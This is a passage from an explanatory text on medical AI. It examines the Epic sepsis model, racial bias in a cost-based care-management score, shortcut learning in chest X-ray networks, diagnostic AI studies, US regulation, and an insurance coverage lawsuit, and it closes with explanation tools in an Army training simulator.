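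### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software, released a model to warn of sepsis early. The original version was a logistic regression that Epic developed on data from three healthcare organisations. Every 15 or 20 minutes it calculated a score from 0 to 100 from the patient's electronic record. Epic suggested that hospitals set the alert threshold between 5 and 8.

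Hundreds of hospitals had installed the model before Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They checked the model's scores for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, counting a score of 6 or more as an alert.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
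| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's AUC was 0.63. It flagged 18% of stays but only 33% of the sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and just 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the sepsis patients it flagged. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whose antibiotics were late, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap between claimed and measured accuracy to two choices Epic made when developing the model. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments. It also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors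 would recognise sepsis, although the patients who most need an alert are those whose doctors have not recognised it. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but rested on an imprecise definition. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of timing directly in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They scored the model three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, each time ignoring more of the later predictions.

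| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until doctors first ordered a test or treatment that suggests sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The original model used antibiotics as an input, so some of its apparent predictive ability came from the doctors' own decisions. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspected that the records revealed which patients clinicians thought might have sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

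The 0.47 may slightly understate the model's performance, because Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score during the period they counted. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria after about 5 hours, while the others stayed a median of 86 hours, which gave many of them far more time to reach a high score. Even so, a warning is of little use if it arrives after the doctor has acted. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

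Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own records. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that Epic also adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis, while telling Becker's Hospital Review that no single definition is universally accepted.

The updated sepsis model is clearly better than the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The updated model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When they counted only predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the updated model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. However, it uses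 boosted trees, which are harder to interpret than the original's logistic regression.

False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed it within the next 12 hours. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

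The new test also can't measure how many cases everyone missed. It counts patients as having had sepsis only if doctors eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it counts those whose sepsis went untreated as not having had it. An alert may also prompt a doctor to place those orders, which would make the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which makes this less worrying, but they did not measure whether the model saved lives. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

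### Cost as a stand-in for illness

American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to help choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used score. They used the score's inputs and outputs and the patients' later health records from a large academic hospital to compare 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white ones.

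The model's inputs came from a year of insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. Its output was a risk score for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The software's developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost, and it did this about equally well for both groups. Let $R$ be the score, $C$ the next year's cost and $H$ the number of active chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues found that

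$$E[C\mid R,\text{Black}]\approx E[C\mid R,\text{white}]\qquad\text{but}\qquad E[H\mid R,\text{Black}]>E[H\mid R,\text{white}]$$

Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the median score, average costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

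Both results can hold because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. An accurate forecast of spending will therefore rank a sick Black patient below an equally sick white one. The COMPAS data have a similar weakness because they use arrests as a stand-in for crimes.

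Counts of diagnosed illnesses can be too low for people who seldom see a doctor, but blood pressure readings and blood tests showed the same pattern. At any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the threshold. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illness counts that would not be available in advance, so a replacement score probably could not reach 46.5%.

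For a more practical estimate, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they trained new models in the same way on the same kind of data and changed only what the models predicted. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of patients with the top 3% of scores were Black. When the target was the number of chronic conditions that flared up, 26.7% were. The illness model was worse at finding expensive patients, since its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. A health system that mainly wants to save money might therefore accept the cost model, but it could not then describe the score as a measure of medical need.

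The doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have given 26.9%.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A neural network that reads X-rays takes thousands of pixels as input and has no labelled features such as "asthma" to inspect. It can also learn shortcuts, patterns that predict well in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied one in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept X-rays from Indiana as an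 outside test.

| Source | X-rays | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 1.0% |

A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the true AUC there could plausibly be from about 0.75 to 0.89.

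The network could do well on the combined images by recognising the hospital. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia but only 20% of those without. If a program ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, it would rank a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it 73% of the time and tie them 25% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tried this rule on their test images.

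They then trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Within Mount Sinai, a network could also tell images taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department.

The strongest evidence came from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues controlled how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When they made pneumonia about ten times more common at one training hospital, the AUC rose on new images from the training hospitals but not on images from Indiana. A developer who tested the network only on images from the training hospitals would have thought it had improved.

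A model can also predict a diagnosis from the equipment used and the patient's posture. Staff often X-ray very ill patients in bed with a portable machine, and the beam then usually passes from front to back instead of back to front. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a way to stop a network from using this clue. During training, a second network learns to predict the beam's direction from the first network's output, while the first learns to produce output that doesn't reveal it. The resulting model performed better than a standard model at an outside hospital. The method only addresses shortcuts that someone has already identified.

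In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee at the University of Washington looked for unknown shortcuts in networks that detected COVID-19. Early in the pandemic, researchers often took their COVID-19 images from one collection and the rest from another, so a network could succeed by telling the collections apart. The networks' AUC was above 0.99 on new images from the same collections and below 0.8 on images from elsewhere.

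In its audit, the Washington team used saliency maps, which highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left and right. The team also trained a separate network to redraw an image so that it would pass for one from the other class, which works like a visual counterfactual explanation. This network often altered the markers and edges. Finally, the team edited X-rays by hand, for example by swapping markers between images, which changed the COVID-19 score.

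They also warned that testing a model at another hospital can fail to reveal a shortcut. If two hospitals both X-ray their sickest patients in bed, a network that relies on posture will do well at both. It may fail at a third hospital, or at either of the first two if the staff change their routine.

### Saliency maps compared with radiologists' markings

Saliency maps helped to find the COVID-19 shortcuts, so a hospital might hope to use them as a routine check by showing the doctor where the network "looked". Saporta and colleagues tested this in 2022. Radiologists outlined ten kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays, and the researchers measured how well the maps from seven saliency methods matched the outlines. They used two measures:

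- overlap, which is the area inside both the map's highlighted region and the radiologist's outline, divided by the area inside either;
- hit rate, which is how often the map's brightest point falls inside the outline.

A separate group of radiologists marked the same images for comparison. GradCAM did best of the seven methods overall, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between GradCAM and the radiologists was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes, which a busy doctor is also more likely to overlook. GradCAM's maps also tended to be less accurate when the network was less confident.

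Arun and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2021 after testing eight saliency methods. The team checked whether each method's maps located the disease, changed when the network's weights were randomised, and stayed similar when the same network was retrained or a different design was used. None of the eight passed every test. Networks trained to outline or draw a box around an abnormality located it better than any of the maps.

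When a saliency map poorly matches a radiologist's outline, either the map misrepresents what the network used or the network relied on the wrong part of the image. A doctor looking at one X-ray cannot tell which. Even when the map highlights the diseased area, the network may have based part of its answer on traces of the scanner or hospital in the image.

### Audits of newer image models

Newer models learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, so nobody has to label each disease by hand. In 2025, Yang and colleagues audited such models, including CheXzero, which had matched radiologists on some tasks. They used chest X-rays from five collections around the world and calculated separate error rates by sex, age and race. The models missed disease more often than radiologists did in groups that already tend to receive worse care, and the rates were even higher for Black women. The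 models' internal representations also contained a good deal of information about patients' demographics, which the models could have used to make a diagnosis, though this doesn't prove that they did.

General-purpose models that accept images need a different check. Microsoft researchers tested six of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5, on six medical benchmarks in September 2025. When they removed the images, the models often still chose the right answer, presumably by using the wording of the question or remembering a published case. Small changes to the prompt could reverse an answer, and some correct answers came with convincing but false reasoning. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the study's error rates are out of date, but a hospital can easily repeat the test by asking its own model the same questions with and without the images.

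### What one patient's explanation would have shown

Suppose each of the four models had come with a faithful explanation of every score. The doctor would have seen something like this:

| Model | Explanation of one patient's score | What exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Asthma lowered the risk | A readable term |
| Epic sepsis alert | An order for antibiotics raised the risk | An outside test that took account of timing |
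| Care management | Low past spending lowered the score | A comparison of the target (cost) with illness |
| Chest X-ray | Highlighted areas of the lungs, and perhaps a marker | Tests at other hospitals and edited images |

Only the asthma explanation looks wrong by itself, and readers would see it only if the display included factors that lower the risk score. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For each patient, they showed the six terms that added most to the risk. The same display for a pneumonia model would never have listed asthma, because asthma lowered the score.

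The antibiotics entry would have seemed reasonable, since patients on antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis. A thoughtful doctor might have realised that the model was repeating the doctor's own earlier decision. But the Epic model raised no alert for the 1,709 patients it missed in Michigan, so nobody would have had a reason to open the explanations for those patients.

A counterfactual explanation of the care-management score would have been misleading. Race was not an input, so changing a patient's recorded race would have left the score the same, and the patient could easily have taken that as proof of equal treatment. The bias appears only when someone compares the health of many Black and white patients who have the same score.

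Saliency maps have trouble revealing hospital shortcuts because the clues are often spread across the image, which is also why LIME could not explain what made a photo look "retro". Zech and colleagues divided each X-ray into 49 regions and found that many of them helped to identify the hospital. The left and right markers stood out only after the researchers subtracted the average signal across the image. A doctor who saw one highlighted marker might dismiss it as noise, but an auditor who went through hundreds of maps could notice how often the markers were highlighted, and then move them to see whether the scores changed.

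## What doctors, patients and regulators ask of a medical model

Testing exposed the faults in the Epic sepsis alert, the care-management score and the chest X-ray networks, but someone found the asthma fault because they could read the model. Some people who study medical AI conclude from such cases that a hospital should ask only for proof that a model works, while others conclude that doctors and patients also need reasons for its output.

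### The case for tested accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never insisted on knowing why a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't know why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on convincing theories. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they thought removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials proved them wrong. London adds that a doctor's judgement can be as opaque as a neural network, since a doctor who senses that a drug won't suit a patient may be unable to say why.

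London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice". If he is right, a hospital that picks a less accurate model because people can read it is responsible for the resulting harm to patients. Suppose a screening programme covers 10,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer, and two models raise the same number of false alarms. If the black box finds 90 of the cancers and the readable model finds 80, choosing the readable one leaves ten more people with undetected cancer.

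London doesn't count the pneumonia model as a counterexample, because it was right that asthma patients died less often under the care hospitals gave them. The mistake would have been to use it for a different purpose, deciding who could safely go home. He wants regulators to limit each model to tested uses, much as they approve drugs for particular illnesses, and he wants trials that compare models with ordinary care.

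A trial of the pneumonia model would probably have revealed the fault eventually, because some of the asthma patients sent home on its advice would have got worse. Reading the model's asthma term revealed the fault before anyone was sent home. A small trial might have missed it, since asthma patients were a minority and better results for everyone else could have hidden the harm to them. London's argument shows that an explanation can't replace a trial, but reading a model first can still prevent a dangerous trial. In this case, using the readable additive model would not have reduced accuracy either, because it did slightly better than the random forest.

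### When an explanation gives false comfort

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods are unlikely to give doctors a dependable explanation of an individual patient's result. They recommend instead that models be rigorously validated, on the developer's own data and on data from elsewhere, and they warn against requiring models to be explainable before they are used.

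A radiologist deciding whether to accept a network's finding of pneumonia on an X-ray may become more confident if the saliency map highlights a spot she already suspected. The map doesn't give her a good reason to be, because the network may still have relied partly on traces the scanner left in the image. She would learn more from the network's error rate on similar X-rays from her own hospital.

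This argument is strong against saliency maps but weaker against interpretable models, where the explanation is the calculation itself. Even a rough post-hoc explanation can help when it leads the doctor to a fact she can check, such as a doubtful blood test. Validation can also give false comfort, as hospitals discovered when the Epic sepsis model did much worse in Michigan than Epic had reported.

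### Reasons for patients and limits for doctors

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. An obstetrician had not told a woman with diabetes about a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. To choose how to give birth, she needed to know the size of that risk and that a caesarean was an option, but not why the risk was so high.

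If a woman's ovarian tumour scores 12% on ADNEX, a surgeon who uses a 10% threshold will recommend the advanced operation. To decide whether she agrees, she needs to know that about 12 in 100 women with this score have cancer, what each operation would do to her, and that some clinicians would set the threshold at 40%. A list of Shapley values doesn't include any of this information.

A patient may ask why her ADNEX score is 12%. Most of the model's nine features describe her tumour, but one is whether the hospital is a specialist cancer centre, because such centres see more malignant tumours. She could reasonably ask what her score would have been elsewhere, and a surgeon who had never seen the list of features couldn't tell her.

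A doctor also has to notice when a model is unreliable for a particular patient, and a good overall test result can hide this. A pneumonia model that is right about 900 of 1,000 test patients could still be wrong about all 20 who are pregnant. LIME and Shapley values don't reveal the problem, because they produce a list of contributions for any input, however unusual. The doctor of a pregnant patient needs to know how many pregnant women the developers tested the model on and how accurate it was for them. The model's list of features is also useful, because it shows the doctor whether the model leaves out pregnancy, which she should take into account.

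London's drug-style approval would deal with much of this, as long as the doctor can see what the approval covers. In effect, it requires an explanation of the model's purpose and limits rather than its inner workings.

### Microsoft's simulated panel of doctors

In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published the strongest recent case for accuracy, a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO. Medical AI typically gets a patient's symptoms and results all at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). MAI-DxO starts with very little and has to decide what to ask. An earlier version of the study, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, explains how it works. A single language model plays five doctors:

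- one ranks the three likeliest diagnoses and updates the list after each finding;
- one picks up to three tests that best distinguish between them;
- one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis;
- one objects to expensive tests when a cheaper one would do;
- one checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After this debate, the system asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

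The researchers tested it on 304 cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are difficult and instructive. Each simulation opened with two or three sentences about the patient. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, had the full case file and revealed a finding only when the system asked for it. If the file had no result for a test, the Gatekeeper made up a plausible one, since "not available" would have hinted that the test was irrelevant. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's answers and found none that gave away the diagnosis. A third model graded each final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct. Physicians took the same test through a chat window.

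*Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of these cases. Physicians were right on 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. The study also included more typical cases from emergency departments, where MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (字母榜, 2026) gives the number of emergency cases as 325 and adds the estimated cost of each approach on the hard cases.

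| | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with references | 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the physicians, who were mostly generalists working alone and in practice would send many of these patients to a specialist. Even so, the gap is large. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes another study in which an OpenAI model outperformed physicians, getting 67% of emergency cases right or nearly right, compared with 55% for the physicians.

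One of the *Science* cases shows what a doctor can learn from the sequence of questions and tests. A patient had been falling for months, with weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 by itself investigated nerve disease and ended with a vague diagnosis that combined several causes. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, identified scurvy as a possible cause, and ordered a vitamin C test that confirmed it. A doctor could check each of these facts and the laboratory result without knowing how the language model works. The doctor could also find gaps in the record, such as a question about travel that nobody asked.

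The written debate doesn't show why the model came up with scurvy, and like any chain of thought, it may leave out what influenced the result. The five "doctors" are also the same model, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between five people, and they may all miss the same disease. Most of the system's ability comes from GPT-5, since the debate added only 4.3 percentage points. A doctor who reads the debate can therefore see how the system organised its work, but learns little about what made it accurate.

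Other possible diagnoses matter as well as the final one, because doctors use them to decide whether to keep looking. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) reports an April study in which models were very accurate on final diagnoses but weaker at listing the other possibilities.

The biggest gap in the evidence is false positives, which Nori and colleagues acknowledge they could not measure because none of the journal cases involved a healthy patient. Suppose 1,000 tired people see their doctor and five have a rare disease. A system that detects four of the five but wrongly suspects 5% of the rest would produce about 50 false alarms, and only about 7% of the people it flagged would have the disease. The *Science* study also did not measure patients' health afterwards. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical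 Center in Boston, but as of October had given no start date. The same hospital has run a feasibility study of Google's system AMIE, in which 98 patients described their symptoms to the AI before an appointment while a doctor supervised every conversation live.

### What American regulators require

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published voluntary transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, developers should tell users what a device is for, how they developed it, how well it performs and where it falls short. They should also describe its logic, but only when that information is available, so developers of black-box models can still follow the principles.

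Some software escapes device regulation altogether. Congress created the exemption in 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, and software has to meet four conditions to qualify:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
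4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

According to the law firm Frier Levitt, for the fourth condition the FDA recommends stating the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describing in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), revised on 6 January 2026 and reissued on 29 January, contains the agency's current interpretation. The revision made the exemption easier to get in one respect. Software previously had to offer a list of options, but the FDA now tolerates a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met, as the law firm Hooper Lundy notes. Software meant for emergencies is still less likely to qualify. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s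 Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA now considers emergencies under the fourth condition because, in its view, a doctor may be unable to review the basis of a time-critical recommendation. The FDA has not defined "time-critical". *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment and that the document never mentions artificial intelligence.

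A chest X-ray network fails the first condition, so it is still regulated as a device. A sepsis alert probably is too, because a nurse who receives one has little time to check it. A system that suggested scurvy to a doctor and showed the patient's diet, surgery and vitamin C result would have a better claim to the exemption. The exemption covers only tools for professionals, so a version that talked directly to patients would not qualify.

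The independent-review test is sensible in one way, because the doctor only has to be able to check the recommendation against evidence, not follow every calculation. But an explanation can convince a reader without accurately describing how the model reached its recommendation. A developer who adds such an explanation may avoid regulation and the testing that comes with it.

A separate federal rule covers electronic health records. Since January 2025, it has required developers of certified records software to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including how they built, validated and maintain it, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). People call this disclosure a model card. The rule could have a wide reach, because more than 96% of American hospitals use certified software, according to National Law Review.

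The health department's technology office, known as ONC, has proposed a rule called HTI-5 that would "fully remove" the requirement for model cards, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The change would take effect as soon as the rule became final. ONC still listed HTI-5 as a proposal in late August 2026, so the duty to disclose was still in force then. EU lawmakers have postponed the AI Act's comparable duties for high-risk systems.

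Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC's reasons include a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. But model cards are most likely to benefit the people who choose a hospital's software, even if few doctors open one at the bedside. A card showing that the care-management score predicted cost would have made clear to them that the score did not measure illness. A card disclosing that Epic dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened would have given them reason to test the alerts' timing. However, a card that only listed asthma among 46 features would not have revealed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. The California Attorney General (2026), in a letter about the proposal, compared the cards to nutrition labels. The comparison is fair, because food labels can influence what shops stock even if most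 customers never read them.

### A patient refused cover

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in a fall in 2022. He had a UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the government's health insurance for older people. According to his family's lawsuit, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home care after 19 days of physical therapy, and the family paid until he died the following year. The lawsuit, which his family and others filed in November 2023, concerns nH Predict, a model that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth acquired the model in 2020 when it bought naviHealth.

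*UnitedHealth Group’s ‘Flawed’ AI Model Wrongfully Denies Elderly Patients Post-Acute Care Coverage* reports that patients on such plans are typically entitled to up to 100 days in a nursing home after three days in hospital, but that the plaintiffs say nH Predict led UnitedHealth to refuse payment after about 14 days. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum denies this. It told Becker’s, for *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, that the tool is only a guide for providers and families, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms.

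A model that is accurate on average could still cause wrongful refusals of coverage. Imagine ten similar patients who need 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 24 and 26 days of care. A model that predicts 17 days for each of them is exactly right on average. If the insurer stops paying on day 17, it cuts off five of the ten too early. Later records would show more stays ending around day 17, so the model would appear more accurate.

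It therefore matters how closely staff followed the prediction. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that managers wanted staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, which is about four hours for a 17-day stay. If STAT's report is right, staff had little room to decide differently from the prediction, whatever the company called it.

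The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their refusals, and that more than 90% of the appealed refusals were overturned. These figures don't establish the 90% error rate that the plaintiffs claim. Out of 10,000 refusals, patients would have appealed 20 and won at least 18, but those cases are weak evidence about the other 9,980, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The figures do suggest that appeals corrected very few of whatever mistakes there were.

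In February 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed. The plaintiffs then sought the company's internal documents. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge granted their requests fully or partly in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* suggests that courts may require insurers to disclose how such tools work. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for a class action. On 17 August they were still opposing UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence, according to *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). At that stage the court had not decided whether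 the case could proceed as a class action or whether UnitedHealth had done anything wrong.

The March order came 28 months after the lawsuit began. Patients can't wait that long, because a Medicare Advantage plan has to give a nursing home patient only two days' notice before it stops paying. Since 2024, Medicare's guidance has allowed plans to use software to estimate the length of a stay, but not to end payment based on that estimate alone. A patient can use this rule only if the notice includes the estimate and what else the reviewer considered.

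London's argument is weakest here. A patient deciding whether to take aspirin cares mainly about whether it works, but Lokken's family were disputing what an insurer owed him under a contract. Babic and colleagues generally think enthusiasm for explainable medical AI is overstated, but Pearson quotes them as willing to give up some accuracy in some contexts as "the price we pay for procedural fairness". A refusal of cover is one of those contexts, because the patient needs to answer the insurer's reasons before payment stops.

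### Information for each decision

| Who | Decision | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Whether to follow or overrule a result | The inputs and their values, the evidence for a recommendation, the patients the model is meant for, and error rates for patients like this one |
| Patient choosing a treatment | Whether to accept the doctor's advice | The risk as a plain number, the threshold and who chose it, and the alternatives |
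| Patient refused cover | Whether to appeal, and on what grounds | The coverage rule, the medical facts behind the refusal, the model's estimate, the reviewer's own reasons, and the deadline |
| Hospital | Whether to buy, keep or switch off a model | What the model predicts and how the developer defined it, the training population, results on the hospital's own patients before doctors act, and notice of every update |
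| Regulator | Which uses to allow | Trials against ordinary care, error rates by patient group, records of failures and changes, and enough access to repeat the tests |

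## Simulated soldiers and trained combat agents

In live US Army exercises, instructors often play the enemy and explain in the after-action review what they planned and how they reacted. When software controls the enemy, nobody can give that account. Core, Lane and colleagues (2006) complained in *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* that military simulators could replay a battle and count its casualties but did little to explain why events happened.

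### Clearing a building in Full Spectrum Command

Full Spectrum Command, which the University of Southern California and Quicksilver Software made for the Army, was an early attempt to fill this gap. It put an infantry captain in charge of about 120 simulated soldiers, who fought insurgents in a virtual copy of the urban training site at Fort Benning, Georgia. The captain first filled in a grid assigning each platoon a task for each phase of the mission. During the battle, the captain saw only what a commander on the ground would see and could change the plan by radio.

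van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, describe how the software turned an order into movement. If the captain told a platoon to clear a building, it split the task in stages:

1. One squad secured the perimeter while the others prepared to assault the building.
2. The assault became a series of tasks to clear one floor each, usually with one squad per floor.
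3. Each floor became several tasks to clear one room each, which went to fire teams of four soldiers.
4. Each room became a set of movement orders that sent individual soldiers to positions from which they could dominate it.

A separate program handled reflexes such as returning fire and taking cover, so a soldier who stopped in a doorway might have been carrying out the captain's order or reacting to a shot. The software also determined the result of each shot by chance, with odds based on the range, the weapon, both soldiers' stances and the target's body armour.

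Programmers had written all of this by hand. Every task had its own C++ function and explicit conditions for starting, finishing and giving up. The captains never saw the code, so the software was a black box to them, but its makers could look up the rule behind any movement.

### The log and the five questions

During a mission, the software logged every shot, every new unit or task, and every change to a unit or task. A mission of 30 minutes to two hours produced thousands or tens of thousands of records. At the start of the review, a set of rules searched this log for nine kinds of event and marked them on a timeline. Six were deaths and injuries, counted separately for friendly soldiers, enemies and civilians. The other three were a friendly unit's first contact with the enemy, the start of a platoon's task and its completion.

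The captain could pause the replay at any point, click on a friendly soldier and choose one of five questions.

| Question | Typical answer |
|---|---|
| What is the platoon's mission? | To clear a building, by securing the perimeter and then assaulting |
| What is the platoon's mission status? | First squad is securing the perimeter; second squad is waiting to assault |
| How is the platoon task organized? | Three squads of nine, nine and seven soldiers |
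| How many soldiers are in the platoon? | 25, of whom two are dead and one is wounded |
| What is the platoon's ammo status? | No heavy ammunition left, and over 75% of light ammunition used |

If the second squad stood outside while the first came under fire, a captain might conclude that the second squad had ignored the order. The second answer shows that it was waiting for the perimeter. Van Lent and colleagues worried that trainees who could not see such connections would blame the software for their own bad orders.

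The log also recorded each shot's chance of hitting, which none of the five answers used. These chances could have helped a captain tell whether a plan was bad or just unlucky. If a squad fired 20 shots with a 30% chance each, it could expect six hits. It would get two or fewer only about 4% of the time, so a captain whose squad hit twice might reasonably put the result down to bad luck and keep the plan.

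### Where the explanations stopped

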